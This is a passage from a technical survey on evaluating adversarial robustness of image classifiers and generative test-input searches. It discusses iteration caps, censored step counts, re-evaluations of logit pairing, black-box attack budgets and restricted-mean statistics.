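For the model trained at 0.1, three-quarters of the correctly classified images are in the middle band. An attack at ε = 0.1 records all of them as survivors, along with images whose nearest error is much further away. If the middle-band images really have no error within 0.1, raising the cap from 20 to 20,000 would change nothing. Only a larger ε can separate the two groups, so the step distribution at ε = 0.1 misses most of the difference between the models.

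The pile-up just beyond 0.1 looks like an effect of training. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) plotted the share of images with an error within ε as ε grows. For a Fashion-MNIST model trained at ε = 0.1 with a related method, the slope changed at about 0.1. They suspect that the model overfits to the budget, with training moving the boundary only just past the distance at which it will be tested.

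They also found that such curves can cross. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training had the lowest error of four defences at ε = 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). The curves for the two Fashion-MNIST models also cross: the model trained at 0.1 has lower error on clean images but higher error at ε = 0.1. For the same reason, a ranking by step count depends on the budget, even when the attack and the cap are the same.

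### What the later steps measure

With steps of 0.25ε, a pixel can cross the allowed range from −ε to +ε in eight steps. From a random starting point, it needs four on average to reach the limit it is moving toward. On the linear model of the previous section, with many pixels of similar weight, the attack achieves 44% of its full effect after two steps, 75% after four, 94% after six and 100% after eight, so the remaining twelve steps add nothing.

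On a real network, some images fail after step 8. As with GAIRAT's late counts, the extra steps reflect a longer search inside the budget, not a greater distance.

The gradient figures make the models even harder to compare. When the gradient turns sharply, many pixels reverse direction, so the image ends up closer to its starting point than the number of steps suggests. This probably happens more in the model trained at 0.2, whose successive gradients were only weakly aligned at first. An image that fails at step 6 in that model may therefore have started closer to the boundary than one that fails at step 6 in the other model.

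### Whether 20 steps are enough

The loss curves flatten before the attack ends, but PGD may have stalled before reaching the highest possible loss. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes. The loss tended to level off below the value reached by Auto-PGD, their own version, which shortens its steps when progress stalls.

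The models that Croce and Hein tested had an average robust accuracy of 54.84% under momentum PGD with a step of ε/4, and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Replacing the cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss made a much larger difference, lowering the average under momentum PGD to 50.42%. The Fashion-MNIST study's step size therefore seems reasonable, and its reliance on one loss is the bigger weakness. The researcher leaves AutoAttack, which uses several losses and includes an attack that needs no gradients, to future work.

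Running an attack for more steps can also change the result. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks with 10 and then 200 steps of PGD, using five restarts for each of two step sizes. Survival fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for another network. Survival at 10 steps had essentially no rank correlation with the drop from 10 to 200 steps (−0.006).

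Drift, a measure of the attack's geometry, predicted that loss much better. Huang and colleagues define it as how much further the iterative attack lowers the model's margin than a single step does, relative to the drop that a linear approximation predicts. Median drift at 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss of survival. This counts against a general claim that geometry is a poor guide to robustness, although drift differs from the gradient alignment measured in the Fashion-MNIST study.

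I would expect a smaller collapse for the two adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST models.

Adversarially trained networks are closer to those of Doldo and colleagues, whose failing images took only 3 to 8 steps on average even with a cap of 1,000. But some images needed far more steps, and nobody has published the longer run for these two models.

### Plots that would settle the claim

The study does support the narrower claim that, at ε = 0.1, a single update makes the ordinary network misclassify many images, while the adversarially trained networks withstand 20 steps on most images. Whether steps-to-failure can rank two robust models remains open.

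The most useful addition would be survival curves for all three models at ε = 0.2, with inputs that survive all 20 steps marked as unfinished. If the linear model is roughly right and the step is again ε/4, the curve for the model trained at 0.1 should fall from about 85% to about 10% between steps 3 and 8. The curve for the model trained at 0.2 should level off near 81%. Failures scattered well beyond step 8 would mean the step counts mostly reflect the search.

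A plot of accuracy against ε would show the distances directly. Dong and colleagues recommend using binary search to find the smallest successful budget for each image, which avoids running the attack at every value of ε. Carlini and colleagues also recommend extending the plot until the attack succeeds on every image. There is little reason to prefer step counts if this curve separates the models equally well.

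The survival curves should also continue past step 20. Doldo and colleagues offer a way to do this with little computation, because PGD with a fixed step size often starts to cycle. Once the attack returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps forever, so the evaluator can stop and record that the run will never succeed. This turns a right-censored run into a definite result, though only for that attack and starting point. In four of their seven CIFAR models, the median surviving image began to cycle after 33 to 40 steps, so a cap of 20 would usually have been too short to detect the cycle.

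Even these plots would mostly show whether step counts agree with robust accuracy. To show that step counts add information beyond robust accuracy, a researcher would need to take several models with nearly equal robust accuracy at 20 steps but different failure times, and check whether the slower-failing models hold up better under a longer or different attack. Training each model several times would also help, because with only one network per training method, a gap of 2.3 points could come from random variation between training runs.

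## What changes when the attacker gets more budget or more knowledge

An image that an attack has not broken by step 20 might fail at step 200, or never. Several groups have tested this by attacking models again with more steps, more random starts or better information about them. Some defences lost nearly all their reported robustness, while some attacks gained almost nothing from four times the budget.

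### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted a defence that worked on ImageNet, where adversarial training had so far achieved little. Their method trains on both clean images and attacked copies, and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\left(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\right)$$

Here f gives the model's logits, x̃ is the attacked copy of the image x, m is the number of images in the batch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. L measures how far apart the two sets of logits are. Ordinary adversarial training only gives both versions the same label. The penalty also trains the model to treat an attacked picture of a dog as closer to its own original than to a picture of another dog.

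They tested the defence at ε = 16/255 with targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. ImageNet has many near-identical classes, such as similar dog breeds, so an attack that only swaps two of those means little. The model kept 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for their adversarial training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. But none of their attacks ran for more than 10 steps or moved a pixel by more than 2/255 per step.

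Ten such steps are too few to use the whole budget. From a random start, a pixel may have to move up to 32/255 to reach its limit, which takes 16 steps, but in 10 steps it can move only 20/255. Even if no gradient ever changed sign, three in eight pixels would stop short of the limit they were moving towards.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) re-evaluated the models that Kannan and colleagues had released, starting from their code, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Raising the PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly, though they give no figure for that run. They then ran their own version of PGD until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and 98.6% of the images received the label that the attacker had chosen. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy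 was 0.1%.

The 27.9% and 0.6% figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the published results came from models they had not released. The architectures also differ, since the original paper describes an Inception network and the re-evaluation attacked a residual network. The drop between 20 steps and the longer runs does hold for a single model.

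On nearly every image, the attack needed more steps to converge on the defended network than on an undefended one, but it eventually reduced both to roughly 0% accuracy. The defence had increased the search effort without increasing robustness. Plots of the loss around test images suggest that the attack needed more steps because gradients were a worse guide on the defended network, where the loss surface was bumpier and sometimes lower close to the original image.

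### Larger steps and thousands of starts

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, kept each model fixed and raised the attack effort in stages, so they report the numbers missing from the first re-evaluation. They also tested two other defences proposed by Kannan and colleagues, which take less computation because they don't need attacked copies of images during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

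The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images from each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The short attack ran for 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the others. The long attack ran for 200 steps on MNIST and 400 on the others. The last column gives accuracy when the long attack is repeated from 10,000 random starts on MNIST and 100 on the others, with an image counted as broken if any start succeeds.

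| Dataset and model | No attack | Short attack | Long attack | Long attack, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.9 | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 65.7 | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 72.0 | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
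| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 41.2 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

The extra effort reversed the ranking on two of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing was 11 points ahead of adversarial training after the short 10-step attack, about level after the long one and 5 points behind at the end.

The long attack took larger steps as well as more of them (50/255 instead of 2.55/255 on the digits, and 4/255 instead of 2/255 elsewhere). Mosbach and colleagues found the default step size on MNIST too small for these models and recommend trying a grid of step sizes and step counts. The many starts account for another 34 points on the digits, but they required 2 million gradient steps per image, 50,000 times the default.

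Adversarial logit pairing did better than related methods that need less compute. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on equal shares of clean and attacked images kept 10.5% accuracy against the strongest attack with the logit pairing penalty, and 7.3% without it. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the penalty made the model more robust or only made adversarial examples harder to find.

### Three reasons for reaching the cap

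An input can survive to the iteration cap because the search was too short, because the search stalled, or because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. If the search was too short, the loss is still rising when the attack stops. If the search stalled, the loss has levelled off where small steps no longer help, although an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the allowed region. The right-censored record is identical in all three cases, so the evaluator needs further tests to tell them apart. Finding an adversarial example shows that the third explanation is wrong for that input, while failing to find one only makes some explanations less likely.

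Running an attack for more steps can reveal that the original search was too short, as the 100-step run did for logit pairing. It helps little if the search has stalled, because a stalled attack can stay in the same place no matter how many steps it takes.

Random restarts help when the stall depends on where the search began. If one start succeeds on an image with probability p, the chance that r independent starts all fail is

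$$(1-p)^r$$

If a random start succeeds on an image with probability p = 0.001, 100 starts all fail about 90% of the time, while 10,000 starts almost never do. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on single digits and found some images like this, where only a few starting points led to a high loss. If r starts have all failed, p is below roughly 3/r with 95% confidence. After 10,000 failures that bound is 0.0003, and it applies only to that attack with those settings.

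If the attack stalls from every starting point, the evaluator has to change the attack. Scaling the logits cut GAIRAT's accuracy by 11 points even though accuracy had plateaued under 100 steps of ordinary PGD. But a different attack is not always stronger. SPSA reduced the accuracy of the logit-squeezing model for MNIST only to 54.1% after more than 1.6 million evaluations per image, while a single 200-step PGD run had reduced it to 39.0%.

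An attack can't prove that no adversarial example exists. That takes formal verification, which calculates how far the margin could fall under any allowed change. In the earlier linear example, the margin was 0.12 and the absolute weights summed to 6. With ε = 0.015, the margin can fall by at most 0.09, so the answer can't change and no search is necessary. For a deep network, a verifier usually computes a lower bound on the margin. The input is safe if that bound is positive, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may be higher.

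Verification gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. If a verifier certifies 35% of the inputs and the best attack leaves 60% unbroken, the true value lies between the two, and the status of the remaining 25% is unknown. In practice this gap is often wide. Mosbach and colleagues note that the certified share is usually too small to be useful unless the developer trains the model to raise it, which may interfere with the defence being evaluated. They added that in 2018 such methods did not yet work at the scale of ImageNet.

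### When a tighter rule gives more successes

Evaluators can sometimes expose failed searches without a verifier by attacking the same images under two rules, one stricter than the other. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) did this in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* with a limit on the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. An attack can reach this limit with a few large changes or many small ones. The limit was 20 in both conditions, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. In one condition, the attack could change each value by any amount, and in the other by at most 64/255.

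They took 700 ImageNet photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly and ran the ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD for 100 steps, five times per image with different random seeds. Attack success, in per cent, was:

| Runs per image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit per value | 88.71 | 91.14 | 91.71 | 91.86 | 92.43 |
| At most 64/255 per value | 92.71 | 93.71 | 94.00 | 94.14 | 94.43 |

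The attacker succeeded more often under the stricter rule, even though every change that rule allows is also allowed without it. The unrestricted attacker should do at least as well, so the gap measures how often the unrestricted search missed changes that would have worked, not a property of the model. The gap fell from 4 points to 2 as the number of runs rose from one to five.

After five runs, 53 images had survived the unrestricted attack. The restricted attack broke 18 of them, so at least a third of the survivors have an adversarial example that the five unrestricted runs missed. The other 35 survived both attacks, and the reason is still unknown.

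Extra runs brought quickly diminishing returns. Without the limit per value, the second run broke 17 more images, and the next three broke 4, 1 and 4. If every run had the same independent 88.71% chance of breaking each image, two runs would have broken about 691 of the 700, but they broke 638. The remaining images are evidently much harder for this attack than the average image, so restarting the same attack is an inefficient way to break them. The total had not clearly levelled off, though, since the fifth run added as many images as the third.

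These figures may slightly undercount the images that at least one run broke. For each image, Shirian and colleagues kept the run with the highest loss, and that run may not produce a wrong answer even when another run does.

More steps did not remove the gap either. FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, ran for 500 steps on the same images and succeeded on 90.29% without the per-value limit and 95.00% with it. The gap was even larger on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, where one run of Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.50% of the images with no per-value limit and 78.75% with a limit of 32/255. For over 40% of the images that survived the unrestricted test, a successful change therefore existed but the attack did not find it.

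### Searching through synonyms

An attack on text can run out of changes to try, as well as search steps. A common attack replaces words with synonyms until the model misjudges, say, whether a film review is positive. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) measure search effort in forward passes through the model, allowing 1,000 per example when generating attacks for training and 2,000 when evaluating robustness.

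The obvious method is greedy search, which tries every possible single replacement at each step, keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and never reverses a choice. The number of passes through the model rises quickly with the length of the text. In a review with 100 replaceable words and 10 synonyms for each, the first step alone takes 1,000 passes. Ivgi and Berant reduce this to 110 by first masking each word in turn to find the one that matters most, then trying synonyms for that word only.

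A larger budget must eventually stop helping a greedy search. The rules usually allow changes to 10% or 20% of the words, so in a 200-word review the search might have to stop after 20 replacements. At about 100 passes per replacement, that takes roughly 2,000 passes, and any budget beyond that would not be used. The search can also miss a successful attack because of an early choice. In an illustration by Ivgi and Berant, the best first replacement lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60 and the second best lowers it to 0.65, but only the second best leads to versions at 0.45 and 0.40, which the model gets wrong.

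Their own attack uses best-first search, which keeps a list of all the versions it has scored and always continues from the one with the lowest probability. It can therefore return to an abandoned branch and keep using its budget until it has tried everything in reach. They report that this attack outperforms earlier ones by a wide margin, and they count an example as robust only if it withstands both this attack and the earlier TextFooler.

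Text also offers a form of verification that images don't, because the number of allowed versions is finite. A 20-word sentence with 10 replaceable words, 10 synonyms for each and at most two replacements has 1 + 100 + 4,500 = 4,601 versions, so an evaluator could test them all and know for certain whether any of them fools the model. The 200-word review has more than 10⁴⁰. A budget of 2,000 passes covers over 40% of the sentence's versions and practically none of the review's, so the same cap searches short texts far more thoroughly than long ones.

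### A fourfold budget that hardly helped

A much larger budget can also gain the attacker very little. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, an ordinary one and an adversarially trained one, with 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ε = 4/255. One attack, BASES, runs PGD against ten surrogates together, which are models that the attacker owns and can examine freely. It then sends the result to the target and adjusts the weight of each surrogate according to the target's answer. BASES succeeded on 81.08% of images against the ordinary network and 2.83% against the adversarially trained one. With four times the budget, its success rate against the adversarially trained network was 2.56%.

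TREMBA, which uses surrogates to train a generator and then searches the generator's latent space, gained slightly more, rising from 3.56% to 5.24% on the robust network, compared with 89.56% on the ordinary one. Djilani and colleagues conclude that a limited budget did not cause the attacks' poor results.

That conclusion depends on which part of the budget grew. For BASES, Djilani and colleagues raised the PGD steps on the surrogates from 10 to 40. In their settings, the attack still made 20 weight updates, so it got no more information about the target than before. The extra steps produced images that fooled ordinary surrogates more thoroughly, which helps little if the robust network has different weaknesses. For TREMBA, they raised the search iterations from 200 to 800, or from about 4,000 to 16,000 model calls. Its success rose by almost half, though from a very low base, so it is less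 clear that TREMBA had reached a plateau.

The robust network has more adversarial examples than these attacks found. AutoAttack, which can use the network's own gradients, succeeded on 43.84% of images at the same ε. So for at least 38 of every 100 images, an adversarial example existed but TREMBA's enlarged search did not find it. Most of those searches either stalled or were still far too short, which are two of the three reasons a search reaches its cap.

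### Knowledge in place of effort

The gap between TREMBA and AutoAttack comes largely from what each attacker knows. Djilani and colleagues' results on the robust ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255 can be arranged by the information available:

| Attack | What the attacker can use | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| LGV | Surrogates only | 2.92 |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and about 4,000 answers from the target | 3.56 |
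| SignFlip | Labels from the target, up to 1,000 queries | 4.29 |
| Square | Confidence scores from the target, up to 1,000 queries | 16.05 |
| AutoAttack | The target's weights and gradients | 43.84 |

SignFlip and Square have the same number of queries, but Square also uses the model's confidence scores, which show whether a change that doesn't alter the label has moved the image closer to the decision boundary. Square succeeded almost four times as often, though not all of that difference comes from the scores, because the two attacks also search differently. Even with its fourfold budget and up to 16 times as many calls as Square, TREMBA succeeded on only a third as many images.

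Access to gradients helps an attacker even more. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who sees only scores could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time, but this would take over 150,000 queries, while an attacker with the weights can compute it in one backward pass. Practical black-box attacks use fewer queries, but their search is cruder.

Knowing what kind of defence the target has can matter as much. Against Swin-L, one of the strongest models in the study, BASES succeeded on 1.26% of images with ordinary surrogates and on 12.55% with robust ones. Robust surrogates reduced success from 81.08% to 17.94% against the ordinary ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks are closer in direction to those of other robust networks, even when the architectures differ, which would explain both results.

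A larger perturbation budget also changed the results more than extra search effort did. TREMBA's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 rose from 3.56% to 32.67% when ε increased from 4/255 to 16/255. Doubling the queries at the larger ε added 5 percentage points, whereas quadrupling the search at the smaller ε had added less than 2. Extra searching helps only if there are adversarial examples within ε to find, and a larger ε includes more of them.

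### Preprocessing the attacker doesn't know about

Deployed systems usually process an image before classifying it, for example by resizing, cropping or compressing it, and an attacker who doesn't know this will waste queries. Suppose a system shrinks an image from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from each small area. Only about 1 pixel in 21 reaches the model, so most random pixel changes will have no effect, and the attacker might take this as a sign of robustness.

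In *Preprocessors Matter!* (2023), Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini studied classifiers that preprocess their inputs, using attacks that see only the final decision. According to Djilani and colleagues, attacks that didn't account for the preprocessing were up to seven times less effective, while attacks designed around it overcame it easily. The preprocessing did not make the classifier itself more robust. Most of the additional effort was due to the attacker not knowing about the preprocessing, and it disappears once the attacker does.

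The ℓ1 study shows the same effect in a controlled comparison. Shirian and colleagues let FMN search for changes to CIFAR-10 images with no limit per value, then cut the change to each value back to at most 16/255. Only 3.83% of the attacks still worked, compared with 91.94% when FMN applied the same limit during the search. Trimming probably hurts FMN so much because FMN stops just past the decision boundary, so losing even a small part of the change puts the image back on the correct side. Auto-PGD, which doesn't look for the smallest change, still succeeded 46.72% of the time after trimming and 92.21% of the time with the limit applied during the search.

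Reports of search effort should therefore describe the attacker. A model that is "unbroken after 1,000 queries" could be strong, or it could be a weak model behind an image resizer that the evaluator overlooked.

### Equal queries and whole curves

AttackBench, the query-counting benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, limits every attack to 2,000 queries, so an attack that uses one forward and one backward pass per iteration gets 1,000 iterations. An attack that restarts must divide its queries among its runs, and any queries an attack uses to tune its own settings count toward the limit.

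The 2,000-query limit is fair to the attacks, but surviving it is limited evidence that a model is robust. Each 200-step run against the logit-squeezing model for MNIST uses 400 queries, so the limit allows only five starts. Mosbach and colleagues used 10,000 starts, or 4 million queries, to reduce the model's accuracy from 39.0% to 5.0%. The first five starts would have produced some of that 34-point drop, but the histograms suggest that other images needed far more starts.

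Two attackers can make the same number of queries and learn different amounts. A backward pass counts as one query although it returns a number for every pixel value, while a query to a black-box system may return a single label. Results for attackers with different access are easier to interpret on separate plots.

An evaluator can avoid choosing one limit by plotting accuracy against effort, as in a survival curve. Dong and colleagues draw such curves for attack iterations and queries, alongside the more familiar plots of accuracy against ε. For a single attack, the longest run provides all the data for the curve. The effort has to include every step of the failed restarts. If an image withstands three runs of 200 steps and fails at step 50 of the fourth, its effort is 650 steps, although a log of only successful runs would show 50.

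If one model's curve stays above another's across the range tested, their ranking in that range does not depend on the cap. If the curves cross, the evaluator has to say how much effort the expected attacker can make. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mosbach and colleagues, the lines for logit squeezing and adversarial training meet near 400 steps, but the points on them come from separate attacks with two step sizes, so proper curves might cross elsewhere.

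The effort axis should be logarithmic because the relevant range can run from ten steps to millions. From 400 to 40,000 steps, the adversarially trained model's accuracy falls by 0.9 points, so its curve is nearly flat. The logit-squeezing model loses three-quarters of its remaining accuracy over the same range.

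## Genetic search in generative models with a cap of 250 iterations

Software testers often look for a classifier's errors by making test images with a generative model, a network trained to produce pictures like those in its training set. They search by changing the latent vector from which the model makes each picture. The search doesn't start from a fixed picture, and no perturbation budget ε limits how far the image can change, so search effort is measured mostly in iterations. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of generator this way in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, stopping every search at 250 iterations. They reported average iteration counts, which mostly reflect the cap when many searches fail.

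### Three ways to make a picture from a vector

Most arrangements of pixels look like static, which is why the search uses latent vectors instead. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, ran a simple search for images with a chosen score, once on raw pixels and once on latent vectors. Both reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced an image with no overall structure, and the latent search produced one that looked like a digit.

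A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network that compresses a picture into a latent vector and a decoder network that rebuilds the picture from that vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also pulls the latent vectors towards a simple distribution, usually a standard normal one, so that nearby vectors tend to give similar pictures.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random vectors into pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell those pictures from real ones. The two networks train against each other. Maryam and colleagues used conditional GANs, which also take the desired class as an input.

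A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a picture a little at a time. It generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps, so generation is slow. Maryam and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates pictures from text prompts, and trained it further on each dataset.

### The search, step by step

All three generators go through the same genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of latent vectors, selects the best and recombines them:

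1. Take a seed, a latent vector whose picture should belong to a known class. For the VAE, this is the encoding of a real test image. For the other two, it is a random vector plus a class label or prompt. If the classifier already gets the seed's picture wrong, drop the seed.
2. Make 25 copies of the seed and add a small random change to each.
3. Generate a picture from each vector and run the classifier on it. The fitness is the probability of the expected class minus the highest probability of any other class.
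4. If any fitness is below zero, the classifier has made an error. Return that picture and the iteration number, and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the 10 vectors with the lowest fitness.
6. Refill the population with 15 offspring. Each takes the first part of its vector from one survivor and the rest from another, cut at a random point (crossover), and then receives a random change (mutation).
7. Clamp the offspring, which means moving any latent value outside the range seen in training back to the nearest limit.
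8. Go back to line 3, up to 250 times.

The fitness is the probabilistic margin that Wang and colleagues used to weight training images. The search needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its gradients.

Mutation adds δε to the vector, where ε is a list of independent standard normal numbers and δ is the step size. If an iteration leaves the best fitness unchanged, δ doubles, which helps the search when it is stuck. When the fitness improves, δ returns to its starting value.

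Maryam and colleagues generated 100 seeds for each generator on each of five tasks. The tasks used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers), and two single ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas. The team ran every search at both a low and a high starting step. Each dataset had one classifier, so within a task any difference in the counts comes from the generator and its seeds.

The iteration counter starts at 0, so a successful search returns a number from 0 to 249. A value of 250 always means that the search failed, so a log of individual runs doesn't need a separate flag for success. The published averages don't distinguish successful searches from failed ones.

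### Failed seeds enter the average as 250

Maryam and colleagues average over all attacked seeds and count a seed as 250 iterations if the search finds no failure. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) instead treats program runs that hit a time limit as right-censored. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2025) label the averages in their conference slides as the number of iterations needed to trigger a failure, which is correct only if every seed fails.

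On MNIST at the low step, the VAE search broke only 4 of 99 seeds, and the published average was 245.41 iterations per seed, or 24,295.6 in total. The 95 unbroken seeds each ran to the cap of 250, which accounts for 23,750 iterations. That leaves 545.6 for the four broken seeds, or about 136 each.

The GAN search broke 8 of 99 seeds and averaged 242.05 iterations across all 99. Subtracting 250 iterations for each of the 91 unbroken seeds, as before, leaves 1,213 iterations for the eight broken ones, or about 152 each. The GAN search therefore took three fewer iterations than the VAE search in the published averages, but about 15 more when only broken seeds are counted.

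In general, if a search breaks k of n seeds and the published average is R, the average among the broken seeds is

$$m = \frac{nR - 250\,(n-k)}{k}$$

This assumes that seeds misclassified at the start are left out of the average, and the SVHN results confirm it. The classifier got 34 of the VAE's 100 SVHN seeds wrong. If those had counted as 0, the average could not have exceeded 165, but the published figure is 178.20.

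The ranking of the VAE and the GAN reverses on all three small-image datasets at the low step:

| Dataset | Generator | Seeds broken | Published average | Average among broken seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 4 of 99 | 245.41 | 136 |
| MNIST | GAN | 8 of 99 | 242.05 | 152 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 44 of 87 | 164.61 | 81 |
| SVHN | VAE | 33 of 66 | 178.20 | 106 |
| SVHN | GAN | 36 of 84 | 182.22 | 92 |
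| SVHN | Diffusion | 66 of 95 | 131.04 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 32 of 39 | 118.90 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 46 of 69 | 140.32 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 78 of 87 | 85.63 | 67 |

The opposite happens on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the VAE ranks above the GAN in the published average but below it among broken seeds. The diffusion model ranks first on both measures on every dataset.

These reversals show that the published averages aren't enough to determine which generator is faster, but the reversals aren't enough either. The VAE's MNIST average comes from four seeds, and if one of them had taken 61 more iterations, the two averages would be equal. The five-iteration gap on CIFAR-10 is also too small to mean much.

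The formula can be rearranged to show where the published ranking comes from. If p = k/n is the share of seeds broken,

$$R = 250 - p\,(250 - m)$$

On MNIST, the VAE's successful searches each finished about 114 iterations before the cap, but they made up only 4% of the seeds, so they lowered the average iteration count by 4.6. The GAN's successful searches finished 98 iterations before the cap, but they lowered the average by more, 8 iterations, because the search succeeded on twice as many seeds (8%).

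### A restricted mean

Medical statisticians use the same average deliberately. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe it as average survival from time 0 up to a chosen point. As *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* shows, it equals the area under the survival curve up to that point. For a count of iterations with a cap of 250, the area is a sum:

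$$E[\min(T, 250)] = \sum_{t=0}^{249} S(t)$$

So the published figures are valid estimates of a restricted mean, which is the number of iterations a tester can expect to run on each seed under a cap of 250, including the seeds that yield nothing.

Restricted means don't give the average effort to success. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* notes that the ordinary mean can be estimated without extrapolation only if the survival curve reaches zero during the observation time. On MNIST at the low step, the VAE's curve ends at 0.96. A generator that breaks 4 of 99 seeds must have a restricted mean between 239.9 and 250 iterations, however quickly it breaks them.

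The average number of iterations among broken seeds isn't a good substitute, because it improves when a search fails on the hard seeds. Suppose one search breaks a single seed at iteration 10 and no others, and a second breaks that seed at iteration 10 and nine more at iteration 200. The averages are 10 and 181, so the second search seems 18 times slower, although it did at least as well on every seed.

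A statistician could also replace each 250 with an estimate of the true effort. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* describes a procedure that fits a normal distribution and uses the mean of the part above the point where the run stopped. But this assumes, as a fitted Weibull curve does, that every seed would eventually fail.

### What a cap of 1,000 could show

If the searches had continued to 1,000 iterations, each surviving seed would have counted for at least 250 and at most 1,000. The published figures therefore put limits on the averages at the higher cap. At the low step they are:

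| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 245–965 | 242–931 | 165–535 |
| SVHN | 178–553 | 182–611 | 131–360 |
| CIFAR-10 | 119–254 | 140–390 | 86–163 |
| Teddy bear | 14 | 98 | 48–57 |
| Pizza | 13 | 173–264 | 84–104 |

On the first three tasks the ranges overlap, so a cap of 1,000 could produce almost any order, and even the diffusion model might lose its lead. On both ImageNet tasks, too few seeds survived for that cap to change the order.

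When every seed breaks, the restricted mean equals the average among broken seeds, so no reversal can occur. This happened on CIFAR-10 at the high step, where the averages were 19.51 for the VAE, 25.78 for the GAN and 14.18 for the diffusion model. Raising the cap would not change these averages. Across all five tasks at the high step, only four of 1,108 seeds survived, three from the MNIST GAN and one from the SVHN GAN, and leaving them out doesn't change either ranking.

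### From iterations to seconds

Each iteration generates 25 pictures, and the generators differ enormously in how long a picture takes. On MNIST, Maryam and colleagues report an average of 0.27 milliseconds for the VAE, 0.70 for the GAN and 960.68 for the diffusion model. Taking these as times per picture, the high-step averages convert as follows:

| Generator | Average iterations | Generator time per seed |
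|---|---|---|
| VAE | 62.92 | 0.4 seconds |
| GAN | 107.46 | 1.9 seconds |
| Diffusion | 26.77 | 10.7 minutes |

The diffusion model needed the fewest iterations but about 1,500 times as much generator time as the VAE. If the reported times were for a whole population of 25, every time in the table would shrink by the same factor, so the ratios would not change.

Even the ranking of the VAE and the GAN can depend on whether effort is measured in iterations or generator time. On CIFAR-10 at the high step, the VAE needed fewer iterations than the GAN, but its images took longer to generate, so it used 1.2 seconds of generator time per seed, compared with 1.1 for the GAN.

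The same iteration cap therefore allows the two generators very different amounts of running time. A diffusion search that runs to 250 iterations on MNIST takes about 100 minutes of generator time, in which the VAE could run about 890,000 iterations. At the low step, the diffusion model broke 44 seeds and the VAE broke 4, but these counts are weak evidence about which generator a tester with one graphics card should choose.

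*GIFTbench*, a later paper by Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, describes the benchmark as a software tool and reports that the diffusion models are up to 10 times slower than the alternatives. The paper's inference times show a much wider gap, with the diffusion models taking from 94 times as long (compared with the large GAN on ImageNet) to over 3,500 times as long.

Comparing test generators by running time also makes sense when their iterations involve different computations. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio et al., 2026) trains a small control network for each test image, passing gradients back from the finished image through every denoising step. One iteration of that training has little in common with one generation of 25 random mutations. The paper compares methods at similar running times instead, and reports 20–100% more relevant failures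 than earlier generators found.

### Step sizes taken from the latent range

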